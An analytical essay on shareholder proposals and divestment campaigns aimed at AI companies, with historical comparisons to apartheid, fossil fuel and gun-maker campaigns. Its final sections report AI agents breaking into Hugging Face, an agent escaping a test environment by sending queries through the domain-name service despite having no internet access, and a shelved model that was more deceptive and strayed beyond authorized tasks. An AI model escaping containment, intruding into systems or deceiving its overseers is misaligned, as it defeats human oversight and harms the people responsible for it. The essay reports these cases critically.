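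When a founder controls a company, the overall result of a vote can hide what the other shareholders wanted. Campaigners therefore estimate the independent vote, which excludes founders and insiders. For example, a proposal to give every voting share at Alphabet one vote won 31.2 percent overall. The founders almost certainly voted against it, because it would have ended their control.

The simplest estimate assumes that every share voted. The founders had 52.9 percent of the votes, leaving 47.1 percent for everyone else. If the 31.2 percent of votes in favor all came from that 47.1 percent, then about 66 percent of the independent votes (31.2 ÷ 47.1) were in favor.

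But some shareholders don't vote. A more general formula is:

*Independent support = votes in favor ÷ (votes cast for and against − insiders' votes)*

If Alphabet had 1,000 votes, the founders would have 529 and everyone else 471. If only 80 percent of the others took part, they would cast 377 votes, and the total would be 906. The 31.2 percent in favor would be 283 votes, or 75 percent of the 377 independent votes. Lower turnout among the others raises the estimate because the founders' votes make up more of the total.

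The estimate also depends on who counts as an insider, because Page and Brin don't own all the ten-vote shares. Suppose the other holders, such as early investors and former executives, have another 6 percent of all votes and also voted no. The 6 percent and the turnout rates are assumptions.

| Turnout among independent shareholders | Support if only the founders are insiders | Support if all holders of ten-vote shares are insiders |
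|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 76% |
| 90% | 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 75% | 87% |

Companies publish the number of votes for, votes against and abstentions on each proposal, so analysts can calculate turnout. But analysts usually can't see how each founder or early investor voted, so they have to assume that insiders followed the board's recommendation. Published estimates of support among outside shareholders differ because some analysts assume full turnout, some exclude only the founders' votes, and some count abstentions in the total, which lowers the percentage in favor.

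These choices don't change the main result for the one-share-one-vote proposal, because every estimate in the table is well above half. They matter much more for a less popular proposal. If such a proposal won 20 percent of the vote at Alphabet, the same assumptions would put independent support between 42 and 56 percent. Its sponsor and the company could then make opposite claims about whether most independent shareholders had backed it, each with a defensible calculation.

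## How have shareholder votes on AI turned out?

By June 2026, no shareholder proposal about AI had won a majority at a listed American company. Most of these proposals would have lost even without founders' control of the votes, which campaigners often blame. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, 2026) counts 12 AI proposals in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, about nine in ten of which reached a vote. Median support in 2026 was roughly 10 percent.

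### The early votes

Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft in 2023, and Meta and Alphabet in 2024, to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. Krist Novoselic, Nirvana's former bassist, presented the proposal at Microsoft's December 2023 meeting and accused the company of "releasing this nascent technology without the appropriate guardrails" (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). The Microsoft proposal won 21 percent of the vote.

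In February 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5 percent of the vote, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*. Hollywood's writers and actors had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI, and shareholders filed similar proposals at Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery.

These results encouraged campaigners, because more than a third of Apple's voting shares were voted against the board on a subject new to most investors. But the request was mild, and Apple could have met it without changing a product.

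### Did support collapse?

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that large investors pay for advice on how to vote.

The drop between 2025 and 2026 mostly reflects different proposals, not investors changing their minds. When shareholders voted on the same request in both years, the results barely moved:

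| Request | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how data centers fit with climate goals | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The earlier fall in support is harder to discount. Some of it came from unpopular new requests. A proposal that Alphabet report on discrimination by generative AI won less than 0.5 percent in 2025, according to vote counts reproduced by Equibles. But support for the older requests seems to have fallen too. Arjuna's misinformation proposal won about 17 percent at Meta in 2024, while a similar one won 9.3 percent at Alphabet in 2026, even though Alphabet's founders hold a smaller share of the votes than Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

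Support also fell for shareholder proposals on other subjects. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) reported that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had pulled back from environmental and social proposals generally. At Amazon, proposals on packaging waste and warehouse safety nearly passed in 2022 but did far worse by 2025, according to GeekWire. The falling averages are therefore weak evidence that investors have become less worried about AI.

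### What if the founders' votes didn't count?

Alphabet doesn't publish its vote results by type of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the votes would have turned out without the ten-vote shares that the founders and other insiders hold.

| Request to Alphabet in 2026 | Lead filer | All votes | Without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | 12.3% | 37.6% |
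| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity, a Canadian fund manager | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Explain how data centers fit with climate goals | Trillium, an investment firm | 7.4% | 22.6% |
| Give the audit committee oversight of AI | The United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on AI's use of water | Inspire Investing, an investment firm | 1.5% | 4.6% |

All five proposals would still have lost. The last column probably overstates outside support, because it is calculated as if all owners of ten-vote shares voted against each proposal.

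Alphabet's outside shareholders rejected the AI proposals because they didn't want them, or didn't want them enough, and not because they were unwilling to oppose the board. By the same method, about 96 percent of them supported giving every share one vote, which the board opposed. That is higher than the previous section's estimates of 66 to 87 percent, which assumed that shareholders would vote at least 80 percent of the other shares. They actually voted about 69 percent.

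Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and its shareholders also rejected the climate proposal, by more than four to one. But the founders' votes explain why the same request got much less support at Alphabet and Meta. Support at Alphabet rises from 7.4 to 22.6 percent without the ten-vote shares, and support at Meta rises from 6.9 to about 18 percent without Zuckerberg's votes, if everyone else voted. Outside investors at all three companies apparently held similar views.

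Founders may have decided a few votes. Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the votes at Meta in 2024. If only four-fifths of the other shares were voted, the 17 percent for Arjuna's proposal would have been almost exactly half of the votes that weren't his. Palantir's founders also have special shares. An order of nuns that filed a proposal there for a human rights assessment says 56 percent of investors other than the founders backed it, but the order has a reason to present the result favorably.

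Founder control has a bigger effect on whether a proposal can return. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have voted on the training data request at least twice, so it needed 15 percent this year to be sure of a place on future ballots. It fell short at both companies, which can now leave it off their ballots for three years. Without the ten-vote shares, it would have easily reached 15 percent at Alphabet. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will return in 2027, but it uses incorrect thresholds.

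### Amazon's 0.001 percent

In 2026, a proposal at Amazon for a worker-focused advisory council on AI won 0.001 percent support, according to Glass Lewis, which cites the result as evidence that investors dislike being told how to govern AI.

The result is very poor evidence of how many investors liked the idea of the council. The proxy statement that Amazon (2026) sent to shareholders has only four shareholder proposals, items 4 to 7, and the council isn't one of them. Someone proposed it from the floor of the meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. Most shareholders had already voted by proxy, and executives could generally vote those proxies against it. The result therefore measures only how few people voted for the council at the meeting.

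If Glass Lewis's 2026 average of 7.6 percent covers ten AI proposals including this one, the average for the other nine is about 8.4 percent.

### Microsoft and human rights

Microsoft has one vote per share, so its results are easier to interpret. In December 2024, its shareholders rejected three proposals about AI's risks to the business, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. The final count that Microsoft (2025) published after the following year's meeting shows how much the subject mattered:

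| Request to Microsoft, December 2025 | Support |
|---|---|
| Report on data centers in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% |
| Report on whether it prevents customers from using its technology to abuse human rights | 26.3% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | 13.4% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas companies | 8.8% |
| Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |

The two human rights proposals grew out of a well-publicized problem. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft found evidence supporting the report and cut off some of the unit's services in September, GeekWire reported.

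The cutoff was a real concession, but it came more than two months before shareholders voted. Employees had been protesting the same contracts since 2024, and the Guardian's reporting prompted the review that led to the cutoff. The investors preparing a proposal may have added to the pressure, but the protests and the reporting probably mattered more.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on the proposal about customers' conduct on December 8, 2026. Another order of nuns, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed it with 55 other shareholders who together own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The previous year's filers held $80 million. The 2026 filers say the summary Microsoft published of its review in June 2026 doesn't explain how the company investigated or whether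 the data helped the Israeli military choose targets.

Support could still fall. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other leading proxy adviser, backed the proposal in 2025, but this year both ISS and Glass Lewis advised clients to vote against two human rights proposals at Microsoft, according to an Anti-Defamation League announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

### Why investors vote no

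Boards usually say they already do what the proposal asks. Meta called a misinformation report "unnecessary" in 2024 because it already had principles for responsible AI and had invested in safety. Alphabet and Amazon have similarly pointed to their existing policies and disclosures. Investors who trust the board have little reason to ask for another report.

Other investors doubt that the proposed remedy would help. Glass Lewis thinks they are reluctant to overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. This is an adviser's view of its clients, not a survey of them, but it fits the vote on Alphabet's audit committee. In the proposal, which appears in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the filer complained that Alphabet had removed human rights from two committees' duties in October 2025, and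 pointed out that Microsoft, Cisco and others had made a board committee responsible for AI. Alphabet replied that it had just created a risk and compliance committee. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may also have worried about giving a busy audit committee more work. Alphabet's audit committee had met 13 times in 2025, while the new committee had met once.

Investors may also think a proposal has little to do with the company. Shopify's board called a request for a human rights policy on AI "a solution in search of a problem" and accused the filer of sending the same template to many companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). NBIM, which manages Norway's oil fund, applies a similar test. It opposed a proposal about Amazon's charitable partners because the subject was not a material risk for the industry. A filer who wants the fund's vote on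 AI safety would have to show that an accident could seriously damage the company.

Politics matters in some votes. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, opposed the 2025 proposal on Microsoft's customers because it saw the proposal as part of the movement to boycott Israel. But investors don't vote only along political lines. A training data request from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won more support at Alphabet than Trillium's climate proposal did. Conservative groups' requests about censorship and political bias won less than 1 percent of the vote at both Alphabet and Microsoft.

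### Deals without a vote

Negotiated withdrawals could achieve more than a vote the filer is almost certain to lose, but there are few clear examples on AI.

Most shareholder votes on AI come from Canada. MÉDAC, a Quebec investors' group, filed proposals asking 14 companies to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct. Nine of the proposals went to a vote and lost. MÉDAC withdrew others, including the one at Power Corporation, a financial group, after talking to the companies. The withdrawals suggest that the companies offered something, though they may not have signed the code.

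The most useful deal for AI campaigners so far protects the right to file shareholder proposals in general. Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to preserve that right through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes the federal rule, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026). The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won this in a settlement after filing a proposal on the subject, and has filed similar ones at Oracle and Procter & Gamble, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The agreement will also benefit the nuns and climate groups that file proposals at Microsoft.

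Amazon has become less accommodating to shareholder proposals. In 2025 it tried to keep 12 proposals on various subjects off its ballot. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, after the staff had stopped reviewing such requests, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reports that SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups asked shareholders to remove four directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, over the exclusions. All four kept their seats.

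Some filers don't measure success by votes or deals. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, which helped file the 2026 climate proposals, told Raimonde that they were "less about the specific percentage" than about alerting other investors to the risk. Alerting investors may be worthwhile, but As You Sow's larger goal is for technology companies to power their data centers without new fossil fuels, and the votes haven't led the companies to commit to that.

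### Has any proposal dealt with catastrophic risk?

Zepralka and colleagues list misinformation, privacy, energy, military uses, jobs and the board's role among the subjects shareholders asked about in 2026. Their list doesn't include loss of control or catastrophic accidents. The request to Alphabet's audit committee came closest to those risks because it covered the development of AI as well as its use, but it was about human rights and didn't mention a model escaping human control.

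Even fairly small investors can file proposals, so cost doesn't explain the gap. The investors who file most often are church funds, unions and climate groups, which have other priorities. The groups most worried about extinction, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, have focused on governments.

A request for information would have the best chance of reaching the ballot. Shareholders could ask Alphabet to report every case in which a model entered an outside computer system without permission, and to state which test results would make it pause training. That would give investors the clear problem that Glass Lewis says they look for.

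Investors in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta haven't yet had an annual meeting at which to react to the security incidents of 2026. All three companies held that year's meetings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and their next ones are due in spring 2027.

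## What have shareholder campaigns and divestment achieved in other industries?

Investors who keep losing votes can sell their shares instead. In other industries, selling has rarely cost companies much money, though it may have helped to turn the public against them. Shareholder votes have had clearer effects, mostly on how companies elect directors and what they disclose, and seldom on what they make.

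### How selling shares is supposed to hurt a company

Divestment means selling shares on ethical or political grounds. If many people sell, the share price has to fall to attract buyers. The company loses no money directly, but it must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, so its cost of capital (the return investors require for funding it) rises. Some projects stop being worthwhile, and the company grows more slowly.

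Divestment's effect on a company's cost of capital depends on how readily other investors buy the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated this effect for the American stock market. Socially conscious investors held less than 2 percent of the market's wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies, whose shares rose and fell almost in step with the rest. Because the two groups of shares are such close substitutes, investors who care only about returns will hold more of the avoided shares for a slightly higher expected return. On these assumptions, divestment raises a company's cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points.

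The table shows what that would mean for a company raising $10 billion. The other two estimates come from an earlier version of the research, which Berk described in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

| Who avoids the company's shares | Rise in cost of capital | Extra return investors require each year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% of the market | 0.44 basis points | $440,000 |
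| As many investors as a responsible-investment trade group counts | 8 basis points | $8 million |
| 86% of investors | 100 basis points | $100 million |

Berk and van Binsbergen also found that share prices hardly moved when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

Some researchers think the effect is larger. Shares in "sin" industries such as tobacco and gambling have tended to earn more than their risk seems to justify. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2014) attributes this to a "boycott risk premium", the extra return that investors demand for holding shares that others avoid. If this is right, avoiding these shares substantially raises the companies' cost of capital, but it also rewards investors willing to own them. Tobacco companies have stayed in business despite decades of divestment.

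Refusing to buy newly issued shares affects a company more directly than selling existing ones, because the company would have received the money. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to fund any project that looks profitable. AI companies have found plenty of willing investors, as Anthropic's stock market listing showed.

### When voting does more than selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare what happens when shareholders vote with what happens when they sell their shares. Each company can pay to stop polluting, and some shareholders care at least a little about other people.

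Suppose a company could prevent $300 million of harm for $100 million. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if it did. If she cares about a stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as her own, the net benefit of $200 million is worth $200,000 to her, so she votes for a proposal to do it. If most shareholders care even this much, the proposal passes.

Selling shares requires much more commitment than voting them, because selfish investors buy some of what the others sell, which props up the price. In the model, divestment changes nothing unless the most committed investors are willing to bear most of the cleanup cost themselves. But if most shareholders are completely selfish, every vote fails, and selling becomes the better choice for the rest.

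The model assumes that votes are binding and that everyone knows the harm and the cost of preventing it, but shareholder proposals about AI are usually advisory, and investors disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether another report would help. The model also leaves out founders whose shares carry extra votes, although Broccardo and colleagues mention that founders might adopt such shares to make engagement harder.

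By the same reasoning, they expect highly qualified workers who refuse to work for a polluting company to have more effect than customers who boycott it.

### Apartheid South Africa

In the 1970s and 1980s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, to put pressure on its white minority government. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested whether this did financial harm by measuring how share prices moved around announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals from the country. It found little discernible effect on the banks and corporations with South African operations, mainly because those operations were a small part of their business.

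That explanation limits how far the result applies to other campaigns. A company that earned 1 percent of its profit in South Africa had little to lose there, whereas a frontier lab earns nearly all its money from AI. Berk and van Binsbergen's argument about willing buyers would still apply to the lab.

Ivo Welch, one of the three researchers, later argued that even government sanctions had done little economic damage. He told the Daily Bruin (2014) that the Johannesburg stock market showed no significant change after the US Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, which restricted trade and bank lending. Share prices are an imperfect measure of economic damage, because South Africa's currency controls kept local investors' money in the country, where they had few other places to invest it.

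Lenders had more power than shareholders. In the summer of 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks did the same, and by September the South African government had suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. Activists had been pressing the banks for years, but a state of emergency had also just made the loans look much riskier.

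A law can also hurt a company in a way that selling its shares can't, because other investors can buy the shares but can't lift a legal ban. In May 1974, Sweden's parliament tied in a vote on whether to ban Swedish companies from operating in South Africa and several colonial territories. It drew lots to decide, and the ban lost. Siming (2026) found that this produced large gains in the shares of companies the ban would have affected. Because chance decided the result, the gains are good evidence that investors had expected a ban to be expensive.

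Supporters of divestment therefore say its critics are measuring the wrong thing. Sam Appel, a student campaigner, told the Daily Bruin that divestment was a political tool, not an economic one. Campus protests helped make apartheid an American political issue in the years before Congress passed the 1986 act over President Reagan's veto. *Divestment*, a report for the University of Cambridge by Quigley, Bugden and Odgers (2020), cites several scholars and Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who credit divestment with helping to end apartheid. But trade sanctions, sports boycotts and resistance inside South Africa also put pressure on the government, and nobody has separated the effects of each.

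### Fossil fuels and the power of stigma

The fossil fuel campaign began at American colleges in about 2011. By May 2020, according to Quigley and colleagues, 1,195 institutions worth a combined $14.14 trillion had promised to divest at least partly. That total counts everything the institutions owned, not what they sold. Cambridge, which was on the list because it had ruled out coal and tar sands, had only 2.8 percent of its endowment fund in fossil fuels. If that share were typical, the group would have had about $400 billion in fossil fuel investments to sell.

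Even a sale that large would not affect most of the industry's funding. Fossil fuel companies raise new money mainly through bank loans and bonds, and state-owned companies, which produce more than half of the world's oil, often have few or no shares for investors to sell. Quigley and colleagues did find some evidence that divestment had made borrowing more expensive. They also quote a finance specialist who said at least eight American coal companies had told regulators that divestment was affecting their ability to raise capital. These filings are only modest evidence, because companies have a legal incentive to mention every possible risk in them, and American coal was also losing customers to cheap natural gas.

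Divestment campaigners mostly hope to work through politics. When a respected university or church sells its shares, it tells the public that the industry is doing something shameful. As the industry loses respect, politicians find it easier to vote for restrictions, which bind every company, whoever owns it. Broccardo and colleagues accept that selling has an advantage here. A shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when someone announces it and when the company counts the votes, while a divestment campaign makes the news whenever another famous institution joins.

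Good evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Quigley and colleagues describe a study of more than 42,000 American newspaper articles from 2011 to 2015, which found that the campaign had shifted the climate debate. Radical ideas such as "unburnable carbon" entered the discussion, and a carbon price came to seem moderate by comparison. Central bankers later adopted some of the campaigners' language about fossil fuel assets that might lose their value.

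The last step, from public debate to law, is much harder to show. A 2015 California law made the state's public pension funds sell their coal holdings, but it did not restrict coal itself. Quigley and colleagues concluded that nobody could establish a firm causal link between divestment and climate legislation. They also found that neither divestment nor private talks with shareholders had materially changed what fossil fuel companies did or how they spent their money. One critic they cite points out that the industry was already very unpopular in opinion polls and kept operating.

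Threatening to sell shares may work better than selling them, because an investor who still owns shares can offer to keep them if the company changes. Quigley and colleagues report that companies in danger of losing their place in the FTSE4Good index, a list of firms that meet certain social standards, were more likely to improve. These companies were probably protecting their reputations, since Berk and van Binsbergen found that leaving a related index barely affects a company's share price. The California pension fund CalPERS also threatened to sell its shares in the French energy company Engie unless Engie relied less on coal, and Engie then reduced its reliance.

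### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

In 2021 a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 persuaded shareholders of ExxonMobil, America's largest oil company, to elect three of its four nominees to the twelve-member board. The fund owned about 0.02 percent of the shares and spent roughly $12.5 million on the campaign.

Engine No. 1 could win because Exxon had one vote per share and no controlling owner. The fund also made a financial case. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020 after years of disappointing returns, and the fund argued that Exxon's board had too little experience in energy and no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Large pension funds and the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed at least some of Engine No. 1's candidates. Many of them might not have backed the same candidates on climate grounds alone.

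In January 2022 Exxon announced a goal of eliminating net emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. Exxon also planned to spend more on carbon capture and other low-carbon businesses, but oil prices rose sharply that year and its main business became extremely profitable again. It then bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output grew from about 3.7 million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024.

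Exxon also became more hostile to shareholder proposals. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital, which has filed several of the AI proposals, and the Dutch group Follow This over a request for faster emissions cuts. The investors withdrew the request, but Exxon continued its suit against Arjuna until the firm promised not to file another like it. In 2025 Exxon introduced a program that lets small shareholders have their votes automatically follow the board's recommendations.

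Engine No. 1 therefore changed who governed Exxon and may have prompted some extra low-carbon investment, but Exxon went on to produce more oil. A similar contest would be possible at Microsoft or Amazon, but not at the AI companies whose founders control the vote.

### Safety reports from gun makers

In 2018, shareholders at two American gun makers won the kind of vote that AI campaigners keep losing. Catholic groups and other religious investors asked Sturm Ruger and American Outdoor Brands, which then owned Smith & Wesson, to report on how they tracked violence involving their guns, what they were doing to make guns safer, and how gun violence might damage their business. The votes came after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, with a Smith & Wesson rifle. About 69 percent of the votes at Ruger and 52 percent at American Outdoor Brands supported the request.

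In February 2019, both companies published the reports that investors had asked for, but used them largely to defend what they were already doing. They expressed doubts about "smart" guns that only an authorized person can fire, and American Outdoor Brands argued that it had more to fear from offending gun owners than from its critics. Ruger's chief executive had said after the vote that the proposal could not force the company to change its business.

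A majority vote for a report on AI safety could end the same way. Critics had asked the gun makers to describe their safety work, not to meet a particular standard, so the companies could comply without making a safer gun. A report would be harder for a company to use in its own defense if it had to include facts the company would rather keep private, such as a count of its models' break-ins.

### How investors won the right to nominate directors

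The most successful shareholder campaign of recent decades was for proxy access, which lets large, long-term shareholders put their board candidates on the company's own ballot. Without it, investors who nominated rival directors usually had to pay for their own ballots, as Engine No. 1 later did.

The SEC made proxy access mandatory in 2010, but business groups sued and a court struck the rule down. The agency had also changed Rule 14a-8 so that investors could propose proxy access at individual companies, according to Proxy Monitor's *Proxy Access*. In 2014 Scott Stringer, who oversaw New York City's pension funds, filed proposals at 75 companies. He asked each to grant proxy access to investors who had held 3 percent of its shares for at least three years, according to The Race to the Bottom's *The Meaningful Return of Shareholder Access (Part 2)*. Posner's *Proxy Access and Leverage*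 reports that two-thirds of the proposals that reached a vote won a majority, and that 37 companies soon agreed to suitable terms.

When New York City Comptroller Stringer's Boardroom Accountability Campaign began, only six companies had meaningful proxy access. By September 2019 more than 600 did, including over 71 percent of the S&P 500, according to the Comptroller's *Comptroller Stringer’s Boardroom Accountability Campaign Delivers 10,000% Growth in Proxy Access* (2019). *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) puts the current total at about 800. Stringer had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the case for crediting his campaign is strong. Business groups had gone to court to stop the same reform, and hundreds of companies adopted it once shareholders began voting for it. Even Netflix eventually adopted it, after ignoring majority votes for four years in a row.

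Proxy access was easier to win than a change in a company's main business because it did not affect products or profits. A board that adopted it gave up only some control over future elections. Proxy access also appealed to investors with no interest in social causes. *Governance Changes through Shareholder Initiatives* (Bhandari, Iliev and Kalodimos, 2016) found that Stringer's announcement raised the value of the targeted companies by about 0.53 percent. The same investors would have to accept a loss if a company agreed to sell less oil or delay a profitable AI model. Stringer could also send nearly identical terms to every company, and anyone could check whether a company had adopted them.

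Because companies gave up little by agreeing, investors also gained less. The 2020 version of the paper found that managers fought proxy access hardest at the companies where it would have helped most, so it spread mainly among large companies that were already well governed. Investors have hardly ever used it to nominate anyone. Engine No. 1 couldn't have used it at Exxon, because it owned far less than the required 3 percent and had not held its shares for the required three years. At a company worth $3 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $90 billion.

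Stringer's office also credits the campaign with prompting 62 companies to nominate 77 new directors who were women or people of color. That would be a more practical result than the unused nomination right, though many others were also pressing companies to diversify their boards at the time.

Investors may not be able to run another campaign like this one because it depended on Rule 14a-8, which the SEC now proposes to abolish. The public comment period closed on November 20, 2026, and McRitchie, who opposes the repeal, expects that the final vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season.

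## Does pressure on one company change the whole industry?

Unlike the campaign for proxy access, most pressure on AI companies targets one company at a time, and rivals can pick up the work or customers it loses. Palantir took over much of the Maven work that Google gave up, and Claude gained users when people canceled ChatGPT.

### What rivals take back

Displacement is the part of a campaign's effect that disappears because rivals gain the customers, staff or contracts that the target lost. A simple formula gives what is left:

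*Net effect = direct effect × (1 − share that rivals recover)*

Suppose a million people cancel subscriptions that cost $20 a month, and 80 percent of them buy a similar one from another frontier lab. The target loses $240 million a year in revenue, but frontier labs as a group lose only $48 million. A campaigner who wants to slow AI down, rather than just punish the target, can count only the $48 million.

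This assumes that a dollar does the same harm at any lab. If some labs are more careful than others, the share that rivals recover has to be multiplied by the rival's risk per dollar relative to the target's. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each million dollars spent at the target adds one point of risk.

| Rival's risk per dollar | Risk removed at the target | Risk added at the rival | Net reduction in risk |
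|---|---|---|---|
| Half the target's | 240 | 96 | 144 |
| The same | 240 | 192 | 48 |
| 1.25 times the target's | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 1.5 times the target's | 240 | 288 | −48 |

If 80 percent of the business that a boycott takes from one lab moves to a rival, the boycott does harm when the rival is more than 1.25 times as risky as the target. If the rival is half as risky as the target, the boycott does three times as much good as it would if the two labs were equally risky.

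Nobody can measure a lab's risk per dollar, and a lab with billions from investors won't cut its research because it lost some subscribers. A lab that is losing ground might take more risks to catch up. But whether a boycott raises or lowers risk depends so much on where customers go that a campaign should probably recommend an alternative and choose it for the quality the campaign cares about. QuitGPT recommended chatbots for their privacy and their makers' politics, which are weak evidence of how those companies would handle a model that escaped control.

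### When displacement rewards caution

Dario Amodei thinks competition for staff can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it sometimes works with customers too.

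If he is right, the pressure works because researchers move to a rival instead of leaving the field. A lab that loses a researcher to a more careful rival has a reason to copy that rival, which it wouldn't have if the researcher had retired. However, this claim comes from a chief executive whose company gains the recruits, and he gives no figures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they fit in. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic also leads the race to build superintelligence, which encourages other labs to race too. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that a leading company has more power to improve other companies' practices but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

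### Pressing the company most likely to listen

Campaigners often go where they expect people to listen. Guido Reichstadter, for example, held his hunger strike outside Anthropic because he hoped to find people of integrity there. Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects a coordinated slowdown and can't be outvoted by Meta's other shareholders, is a much less appealing target.

Campaigns have good reasons to start with a responsive company. It is more likely to give in, and its concession shows that the change is practical, which makes it harder for other companies to call the same demand impossible. Suppose a campaign has a 40 percent chance of getting a responsive lab to adopt a measure that would cut risk by 10 points, and rivals would undo half of the benefit. The expected reduction is 2 points. If the campaign instead has a 5 percent chance of getting a stubborn lab to adopt a measure that would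 cut risk by 30 points, and rivals would undo a fifth of the benefit, the expected reduction is only 1.2 points.

But if rivals would undo 80 percent of the benefit at the responsive lab, the expected gain there falls to 0.8 points, and the stubborn lab becomes the better target. Repeated pressure on the same company also penalizes it for responding. Executives elsewhere may learn that concessions attract more demands and that campaigners go away when a company flatly refuses.

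A campaign can avoid some of this by asking the responsive company to do things that affect its rivals, such as supporting a law, publishing its safety methods or promising to slow down if named competitors do. It should also check its assumptions about which companies are responsive. Anthropic had the more cautious reputation, but *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

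### OpenAI slowed down three times

OpenAI held back training or a release three times in the summer and fall of 2026, without waiting for its competitors:

| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its newest models | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks from late July; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
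| Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got out of a test environment | September 20 to October 1 |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the first pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, and this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers, and OpenAI won't pass that cost on to customers.

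Those measures didn't prevent the next escape. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numbers (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost" but didn't give a figure.

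The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Such a model might also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it.

These decisions are good evidence that a frontier lab will accept some delay on its own, but the delays were short. ChatGPT kept running during them, so OpenAI lost time but not current sales. Ten days after announcing the first pause, it began training a much more powerful model. GPT-6 Astra itself came out on September 3, first to a limited group of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

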